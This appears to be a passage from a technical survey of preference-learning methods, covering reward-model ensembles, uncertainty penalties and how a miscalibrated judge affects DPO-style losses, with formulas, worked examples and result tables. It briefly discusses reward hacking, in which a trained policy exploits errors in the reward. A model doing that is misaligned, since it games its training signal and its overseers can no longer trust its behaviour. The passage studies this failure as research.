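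The best method depended on the direction of the length bias. When longer summaries won in at most half of the pairs, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. These training sets were harder because their bias opposed the oracle's preference for longer summaries. When longer summaries won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the KL term to plain DPO gave no advantage over the distillation methods, so matching a reward model seems to matter more than the KL penalty.

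Fisch and colleagues also tracked which reward model the policy matched on each example. When the training set favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones, and vice versa. This may explain the ensemble's success, since some of its members did not share the training set's bias. But Fisch and colleagues knew the bias was about length and designed the ensemble around it. It would be useful to compare the ensemble with a single reward model trained on a rebalanced subset, because rebalancing alone might account for much of the gain.

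The gains were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble method won 65.8% of comparisons with the supervised starting model, single-model distillation won 65.6% and plain DPO won 64.2%. In direct comparisons with plain DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

### Why an ensemble needs different errors

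Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run, but it gave no gain. Such checkpoints share training data and a starting point, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. A set of nearly identical reward models is no more likely than a single model to contain a good approximation to the true reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a similar pattern when they used ensembles in reinforcement learning and to choose among generated responses. Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both kinds beat individual reward models, but because some errors were common to every member, neither eliminated reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward.

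Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much an average of judges gains from each extra member. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of c, the average is as reliable as one from

J / [1 + (J − 1)c]

independent judges. Five judges with uncorrelated errors count as five. At a correlation of 0.5 they count as about 1.7, and at 0.9 as only 1.1. The formula applies to averaging rather than to Fisch and colleagues' minimum, but it shows how little near-copies add. Judges with opposite length biases are more useful, because their errors partly cancel.

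Disagreement among judges is therefore an incomplete measure of doubt, because a bias shared by every reward model doesn't widen a set based on their spread. Afrin and Shihab prove that such an error can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, for example, the scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as human labels. Comparing the ensemble with one stronger judge is not enough, because random errors in that judge's scores can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside sources with independent errors make it possible to distinguish them.

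### Lowering the reward of uncertain responses

Doubt can also apply to individual responses. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, assume that each estimated reward r(x, y) is within κ(x, y) of the true reward. In the worst case, every reward is lower by its full κ, which gives the policy

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp([r(x, y) − κ(x, y)] / β) / Z(x).

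This is the ordinary DPO solution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ / β) and then normalised. In principle, one can therefore reweight an existing DPO model instead of retraining it.

The size of κ depends on how often the dataset compares a response with others. Ahmed and colleagues treat the responses to a prompt as points in a network, where the number of comparisons between two responses sets the strength of their link. A response with few or indirect links has a larger κ. This approach suits a small set of actions that appear in many comparisons, but in most language model datasets each response appears in only one pair. Both responses in a pair then have the same κ, so the penalties cancel in the odds between them.

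Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, had already identified this cancellation. They subtract an uncertainty u from each reward, which leads to the loss

−log σ(h + u_winner − u_loser).

Only the difference between the two responses' uncertainties affects the correct margin. Suppose the running pair's true reward gap is 0.85. If both responses have an uncertainty of 0.5, the correct margin is still 0.85. If y₁ has 0.5 and y₂ has 0.2, the margin falls to 0.55, but if the values are swapped, it rises to 1.15. A penalty meant to make training cautious can therefore increase the distance from the reference model.

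Fisch and colleagues' objective avoids this because it measures improvement over the reference model. If the policy raises the probability of y₁ relative to y₂, the worst case lowers the reward of y₁ and raises that of y₂. With uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.2, the margin would be 0.85 − (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.15, whichever response had the larger uncertainty. Houliston and colleagues also derive a version that adds the two uncertainties.

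Their main method instead multiplies each response's implicit reward by exp(u / τ), where τ controls the strength of the penalty, so equal uncertainties no longer cancel. If both multipliers are 2, the running pair's final margin is half of 0.85. But the gradient at the start of training is twice as large, even though they want to weaken updates on uncertain pairs. When the multipliers differ, the term containing Z(x) no longer cancels either, and their loss leaves it out. They report better results than plain DPO with GPT-2 Medium on Anthropic's dialogues, using an ensemble to estimate the uncertainties.

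Ahmed and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a gridworld, a simple simulated environment with safe and risky actions. Their method earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and had 73% fewer safety violations. Their language model test used Qwen2.5-0.5B and replaced the network-based κ with an ambiguity score from the model's log-probabilities. Reweighting left preference accuracy at 58%, with a confidence interval that included chance. It increased the average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses from 22.0 to as much as 23.1.

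## When does a calibrated judge help, and when does a miscalibrated one do harm?

A miscalibrated judge may not harm the policy if it exaggerates every preference by the same factor, because tuning β can remove the error. Errors that vary from pair to pair do more harm, and some losses are much more sensitive to them than others.

### A uniform error acts like a change in β

Suppose the true probability that y₁ wins is p, and the judge multiplies the true log-odds by the same constant k on every pair:

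log [p̂ / (1 − p̂)] = k · log [p / (1 − p)].

A judge with k above 1 is overconfident, and one with k below 1 is underconfident. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true log-odds equal the true reward gap d, so the judge's log-odds equal k·d. Conservative DPO and reward distillation both reach their minimum when the implicit margin h matches the judge's log-odds. Writing L for the log-ratio difference, so that h = β·L, this gives

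β · L = k · d, or L = d / (β / k).

A perfectly calibrated judge would give the same L with a coefficient of β / k. Training with an overconfident judge therefore reaches the RLHF solution for the true reward, but with a weaker KL penalty than intended. Multiplying β by k restores the intended solution.

For example, suppose 75% of people prefer y₁ but the judge gives it a probability of 0.99. The true log-odds are 1.10, so at β = 0.1 the correct target is 11 nats. The judge's log-odds are 4.60, which raises the target to 46 nats and multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₂ by about 10²⁰ instead of 59,000. The judge's log-odds are k ≈ 4.2 times the true value, so raising β to 0.42 brings the target back to 11 nats. If the judge gave 0.60 instead, the target would be only 4.1 nats, and lowering β to 0.037 would correct it.

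The factor k is the temperature T in temperature scaling. Dividing the judge's log-odds by 4.2 before training has the same effect on the target as multiplying β by 4.2. Someone who tunes β by the quality of the trained model may therefore correct a uniform error without measuring it. Someone who keeps β fixed may blame the judge or the loss for a drift that a different β would have prevented.

For reward distillation, the equivalence holds throughout training. Replacing d with k·d and β with k·β multiplies the squared loss by k², which only changes the effective learning rate. For conservative DPO, it holds only if the policy can fit each pair separately. Suppose the policy can't distinguish two equally large groups of pairs, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Calibrated labels average 0.65, which gives a target of 6.2 nats at β = 0.1. With k = 2, the labels become 0.99 and 0.31, but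 their average is still about 0.65, so doubling β cuts the target to 3.0 nats. Doubling β overcorrects because conservative DPO averages probabilities rather than log-odds.

### Errors that β cannot undo

Suppose a dataset has a coding question and an essay prompt, and 75% of people prefer y₁ on both. The judge correctly gives 0.75 on the coding question, but it gives 0.99 on the essay prompt because it overrates y₁'s polished style. The target should be 11 nats in both cases.

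| β | Coding question (judge gives 0.75) | Essay prompt (judge gives 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 nats | 46 nats |
| 0.2 | 5.5 nats | 23 nats |
| 0.42 | 2.6 nats | 11 nats |

At every β, the policy moves 4.2 times as far on the essay prompt as on the coding question, so no single β suits both. Fitting a separate temperature for each kind of prompt would solve the problem but requires human labels for each kind.

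*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists dependence on the prompt as an unsolved problem in reward model calibration. The same score can correspond to different probabilities of good quality for code and for creative writing. The guide recommends Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset, but warns that a single fit for all prompts misses this variation.

For example, in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested two judges that estimate the probability that a single answer is correct, and fitted each judge's Platt scaling on maths problems. One judge's probabilities came from the output tokens of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fit lowered its ECE on maths from 0.133 to 0.062 but raised it from 0.094 to 0.115 on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects. The other judge, which the researchers' company built from the same Qwen model, improved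 on both, with its ECE on MMLU-Pro falling from 0.096 to 0.074.

Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar or unusually hard material. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the company's judge to train a small Qwen model on maths. On the full set of training problems, the judge's average probability stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. On the problems that the model mostly failed, the judge's average was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. Both runs used the same Platt scaling, and no single adjustment could have corrected both errors because they were in opposite directions.

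These were online experiments, in which the judge scored new answers throughout training. In offline training the labels are fixed, but the dataset may still contain responses from models that were missing from the calibration sample. Anyone who builds a second dataset from the trained policy's responses should also check the calibration again.

The worst case is a judge that confidently prefers the response most people reject. If 75% of people prefer y₂ but the judge gives y₁ 0.99, the correct target is −11 nats, but the judge's label sets it to +46. Raising β to 0.42 reduces this to +11, but no positive β or temperature can make it negative.

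### When the judge's doubt is about a fact

Even perfect calibration doesn't always give the best margin. In the treaty-date example, the judge is 70% sure that y₁ is right. Suppose 99% of readers who know the date would prefer the correct response. The calibrated probability that an informed reader prefers y₁ is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70.

If the reward gap between two responses has a 70% chance of being 4.60 and a 30% chance of being −4.60, conservative DPO with β = 0.1 would set a target of about 8.3 nats for the difference between their policy-to-reference log-ratios. But the RLHF objective uses the average reward, so the best policy under this uncertainty depends on the expected reward gap, which is 0.7 × 4.60 − 0.3 × 4.60 = 1.84. Dividing by β gives a target of about 18 nats.

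The soft label therefore makes the policy more cautious than the objective requires. This caution may be desirable, but when the 0.7 reflects the judge's uncertainty about which response is correct, the right margin also depends on how much better the correct response is.

### How each loss responds to a miscalibrated judge

The table below compares the losses on one pair, where 75% of people prefer y₁. Each cell gives the gradient factor at the start of training and the log-ratio difference at which training on the pair would stop, with β = 0.1. A positive factor favours y₁. Robust DPO uses one minus the judge's confidence as its flip rate.

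| Loss | Calibrated (0.75) | Overconfident (0.99) | Underconfident (0.60) | Confident reversal (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label DPO | 0.50, no stop | 0.50, no stop | 0.50, no stop | −0.50, no stop |
| Conservative DPO | 0.25, 11 nats | 0.49, 46 nats | 0.10, 4.1 nats | −0.49, −46 nats |
| Robust DPO | 1.00, no stop | 0.51, no stop | 2.50, no stop | −0.51, no stop |
| Geometric DPO | 0.25, no stop | 0.49, no stop | 0.10, no stop | −0.49, no stop |
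| Reward distillation | 1.10, 11 nats | 4.60, 46 nats | 0.41, 4.1 nats | −4.60, −46 nats |

Hard-label DPO ignores confidence, so only the reversal affects it. Conservative DPO and reward distillation have the same targets, but the reversal initially affects distillation about nine times as strongly.

Robust DPO responds to miscalibration in the opposite direction from the other losses. An underconfident judge overstates the flip rate, which makes the updates larger and can remove the finite margin, so underconfidence is more dangerous than overconfidence for this loss.

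An overconfident judge turns geometric DPO nearly back into hard-label DPO. Two pairs with correct soft labels of 0.7 and 0.95 have weights of 0.40 and 0.90. If the judge multiplies their log-odds by 4, the weights become 0.93 and 1.00, and the loss barely distinguishes the doubtful pair from the clear one. Raising β can't restore the difference. This probably matters in practice, because *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports that labels on popular datasets clustered near 1.

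Underconfidence does less damage to geometric DPO. If the judge divides the log-odds by 4, the weights fall to 0.11 and 0.35, so the clear pair counts 3.3 times as much as the doubtful one instead of 2.25 times. The weights keep their order and most of their spread, and a larger β or learning rate can make up for the smaller updates.

### Tests with inaccurate ratings

Viano and colleagues provide both a theorem and experiments on inaccurate confidence. They measure the error of the ratings as

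Err(r̂) = average of (true reward gap − rating gap)²,

taken over pairs of responses from the model that generated the dataset. In these terms, their bound on how far Rating DPO falls short of the best policy is a constant times

√( C · min { Err_DPO, Err(r̂) } ).

Err_DPO is the corresponding error bound for learning from the hard labels alone, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. C is large if some policy under consideration favours responses that are rare in the dataset. The theorem holds for any pattern of rating errors, including random noise and a bias towards one style.

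The guarantee depends on setting the trust parameter β₁ to β · Err(r̂) / Err_DPO. As the ratings get worse, this value grows and Rating DPO approaches plain DPO. Someone who knows how inaccurate the ratings are can therefore discount them enough to do no worse than plain DPO's guarantee, but the theorem doesn't protect someone who trusts bad ratings. Err(r̂) also counts errors that rescaling would remove. If every rating gap is too large by the same factor, a gap of 4.60 where the true gap is 1.10 still contributes 12.2 to the average.

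Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10% or 30% of the training data and trained Llama-3.1-8B. As the number of swaps increased, performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40, which makes training rely heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings led to a similar conclusion, and tests with other starting models showed the same trend. β₁ = 1/10 had also worked best with the original ratings on Zephyr-7B, so making training more robust did not appear to reduce performance.

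Trust in the ratings matters so much because the loss uses it to scale each pair's gradient. For a pair with a one-point rating gap at β = 0.1, setting β₁ = 1/10 gives an initial gradient factor of 0.73 if the ratings are intact and 0.27 if they are swapped. Setting β₁ = 1/40, which places more trust in the ratings, changes these factors to 0.98 and 0.02. The policy therefore still learns something from the swapped pair at the lower level of trust, but almost nothing at the higher one.

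However, the swaps left the recorded winner unchanged, so there was always a correct label to counteract the bad rating. If a single judge supplies both the winner and the rating gap, a confident mistake reverses both. The swaps and the noise were also random, and a systematic error, such as inflated ratings for one style, would be a harder test.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also analyses judge errors, but makes the stronger assumptions that the errors in a judge's scores are independent and, with high probability, no larger than δ. The number of training examples needed then includes a term proportional to δ², and the error in each preference probability is at most δ / 2. The paper proposes rerunning the judge with different random seeds to reduce the variance, but this would not remove a consistent bias towards polished writing.

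### Calibrated win rates for image models

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace raw reward scores with win rates. Their method, Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO), trains diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The starting model generates 16 images for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The calibrated reward of image i is its average predicted win rate against the others:

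R(i) = average over j ≠ i of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

CaPO then selects the images with the highest and lowest rewards and applies reward distillation. It trains the model with a squared loss so that the model's implicit margin matches the difference between the images' calibrated rewards, which is at most 1.

The transformation limits the effect of an inflated reward scale. Suppose three images have raw scores of 0, 1 and 3. The best and worst differ by 3 in raw reward and by 0.76 in calibrated reward. If the reward model multiplied all its scores by 10, the raw gap would grow to 30, but the calibrated gap only to 1.00. With a very overconfident reward model, CaPO's target for the best and worst images is therefore about 1 on every prompt. Lee and colleagues use the same target for identity preference optimization (IPO), so in this case CaPO loses information about the size of the gap, much as geometric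 DPO does.

CaPO's win rates are calibrated in a sense closer to InfAlign's than to the usual one, so if the reward model ranks the wrong image higher, CaPO will too.

Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL with one reward model at a time. The results below are from training with VILA, which scores how attractive an image is. Each percentage is a win rate over the starting model, as judged by one automatic scorer.

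| Method | Attractiveness | Match to the prompt | General preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 46.4% | 52.6% |
| IPO | 76.1% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| CaPO | 83.1% | 49.6% | 54.1% |

DPO made the images more attractive but noticeably worse at matching the prompt. CaPO improved attractiveness slightly more, with almost no decline in prompt matching. Comparing CaPO with IPO is more informative because both use a squared loss and differ mainly in their targets. The comparison suggests that a target based on the size of the gap works better than a constant one. Lee and colleagues chose β separately for each method, so a difference in scale alone is unlikely to explain the result.

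But none of the runs used the same loss to match raw reward gaps, so the experiments don't show whether calibrating the rewards was better than using them directly. The human evaluation favored CaPO less clearly than the automatic scores did. In a study with 200 prompts and five raters per pair, CaPO won 54.5% of comparisons with the starting model and 52.0% with a version trained by DPO on human preferences.

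### Soft, hard and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

The earliest relevant evidence comes from reward model training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model chose the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle. The paper used the normalised probabilities of the two choices as soft labels for a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons), then trained the policy with reinforcement learning. The preference model's data contained 182,831 comparisons labelled this way and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

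When the judge answered without reasoning first, soft labels worked much better than hard labels. The researchers suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and a reliability diagram for the 52-billion-parameter judge supported this. Soft and hard labels from the same judge have the same winner, so the comparison holds accuracy fixed. It shows that reasonably calibrated confidence works better than no confidence information, though the paper describes the improvement only qualitatively.

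When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Clamping the labels to between 20% and 80%, which replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit, improved results slightly. Clamping them to between 40% and 60% improved results further. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

Clamping doesn't recover the lost confidence information. If nearly all the original labels are close to 0 or 1, clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6 turns nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6, which is close to label smoothing with a constant ε of 0.4. These labels are probably underconfident, since a judge worth using should be right more than 60% of the time.

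The improvement could also have come from a change in reward scale, which is equivalent to a change in β. A label of 0.99 implies a reward gap of 4.60, and a label of 0.6 a gap of 0.41. The preference model's rewards for harmlessness would then be about 11 times smaller, but all the reinforcement learning runs used the same hyperparameters. Unless another step rescaled the rewards, clamping would have strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward. It would also have reduced the influence of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, because the human labels for helpfulness were unchanged. Either effect could have made the responses less extreme without improving calibration.

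### Recalibrating a judge while keeping its verdicts fixed

Comparing a well-calibrated judge with a poorly calibrated one doesn't isolate the value of calibration, because the judges probably also differ in accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that the calibration of reward models correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with their accuracy on benchmarks. It leaves the effects of miscalibration on trained policies to future work.

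Agnihotri and Kapoor come close to a controlled test. Their two judges used the same underlying model, prompt and calibration procedure, but produced probabilities differently. On answers from the policy in training, the company's judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the judge based on token probabilities. The policy trained with the better-calibrated judge solved 76.8% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500, and the other policy solved 75.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, and each result comes from a single training run.

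The test could have shown only a small benefit from better calibration. A policy trained with the correct answers as its reward reached 76.9%, only 1.4 points more than the policy trained with the worse-calibrated judge. In 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, all the answers were right or all were wrong, so neither judge provided much useful information about which to reinforce. The better-calibrated judge also ranked answers more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.943, so even a clear difference between the policies would not have shown that calibration caused it.

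*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects a reward model's scores separately for each human rater, using a slope and an offset that it pulls towards the average for all raters. As long as the slope is positive, the correction can't change which response has the higher score. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%, while the error in predicting individual ratings fell by 8.58%.

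Raj then trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The run with uncorrected rewards collapsed once the policy's KL divergence reached 1.0, but the run with corrected rewards did not. This suggests that recalibration can matter even when accuracy stays the same, although PPO generates new responses during training and uses rewards differently from an offline loss.

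The benefit could be smaller for DPO-style losses. When one rater scores both responses in a pair, the offset cancels in the difference, so a margin loss would benefit only from correcting the slope. Correcting only the slope reduced the rating error by 0.74%, compared with 7.46% for correcting only the offset. Raj also relabelled preference pairs with corrected rewards and trained new DPO policies, which improved accuracy on held-out pairs by 12.9 points on Mistral-7B. But relabelling can change which response wins, so that experiment no longer holds label accuracy fixed.

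A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that recalibrated a judge, kept all its verdicts and retrained a policy with an offline preference loss. Such an experiment would be fairly simple because temperature scaling preserves every winner, so researchers could create several versions of one dataset with different temperatures. However, if they tuned β for each version, reward distillation should give nearly the same policy. They would learn more by inflating the judge's confidence only for certain prompts or styles and measuring whether separate temperatures for each group repaired the damage.

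### What each loss needs from the judge

Hard-label DPO only needs the judge to pick the correct winner, so recalibration can't improve it unless the new probabilities change some verdicts. Robust DPO also needs an accurate estimate of the judge's overall error rate, and the judge's errors must be random enough to cancel across similar pairs.

Geometric DPO and Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization give more weight to pairs the judge is more confident about, so they depend mainly on how the judge's confidences rank the pairs. The exact values matter less, provided they don't cluster near 1. Training on just the most confident 30% of pairs uses only the ranking, so it works equally well with an overconfident judge as long as the judge doesn't give many pairs the same confidence.

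Conservative DPO and reward distillation depend on the judge's exact confidence values, because each value sets the final margin for its pair. If the judge's log-odds are all off by the same factor, tuning β can mostly correct for it, but their relative sizes must be right. Calibration alone is not enough, because labels from the constant judge described earlier would teach conservative DPO the same margin for close and clear pairs.

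ECE is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a judge will do. Suppose people prefer y₁ in 75% of pairs, whatever the prompt. A judge that always gives 0.99 has an ECE of 0.24, but raising β to 0.42 corrects all its targets. The judge in the two-prompt example has an ECE of only 0.12 if half the pairs are coding questions and half are essays, yet no single β corrects both halves.

It is more useful to fit separate temperatures for each kind of prompt, and for pairs where the judge favours the longer response and pairs where it favours the shorter one. If the temperatures are similar, a single value of β can compensate for the error. If they differ, each group needs its own correction before training. In a group where people prefer the judge's choice less than half the time, no positive temperature can correct the judge's confidence, so the pairs need new labels.
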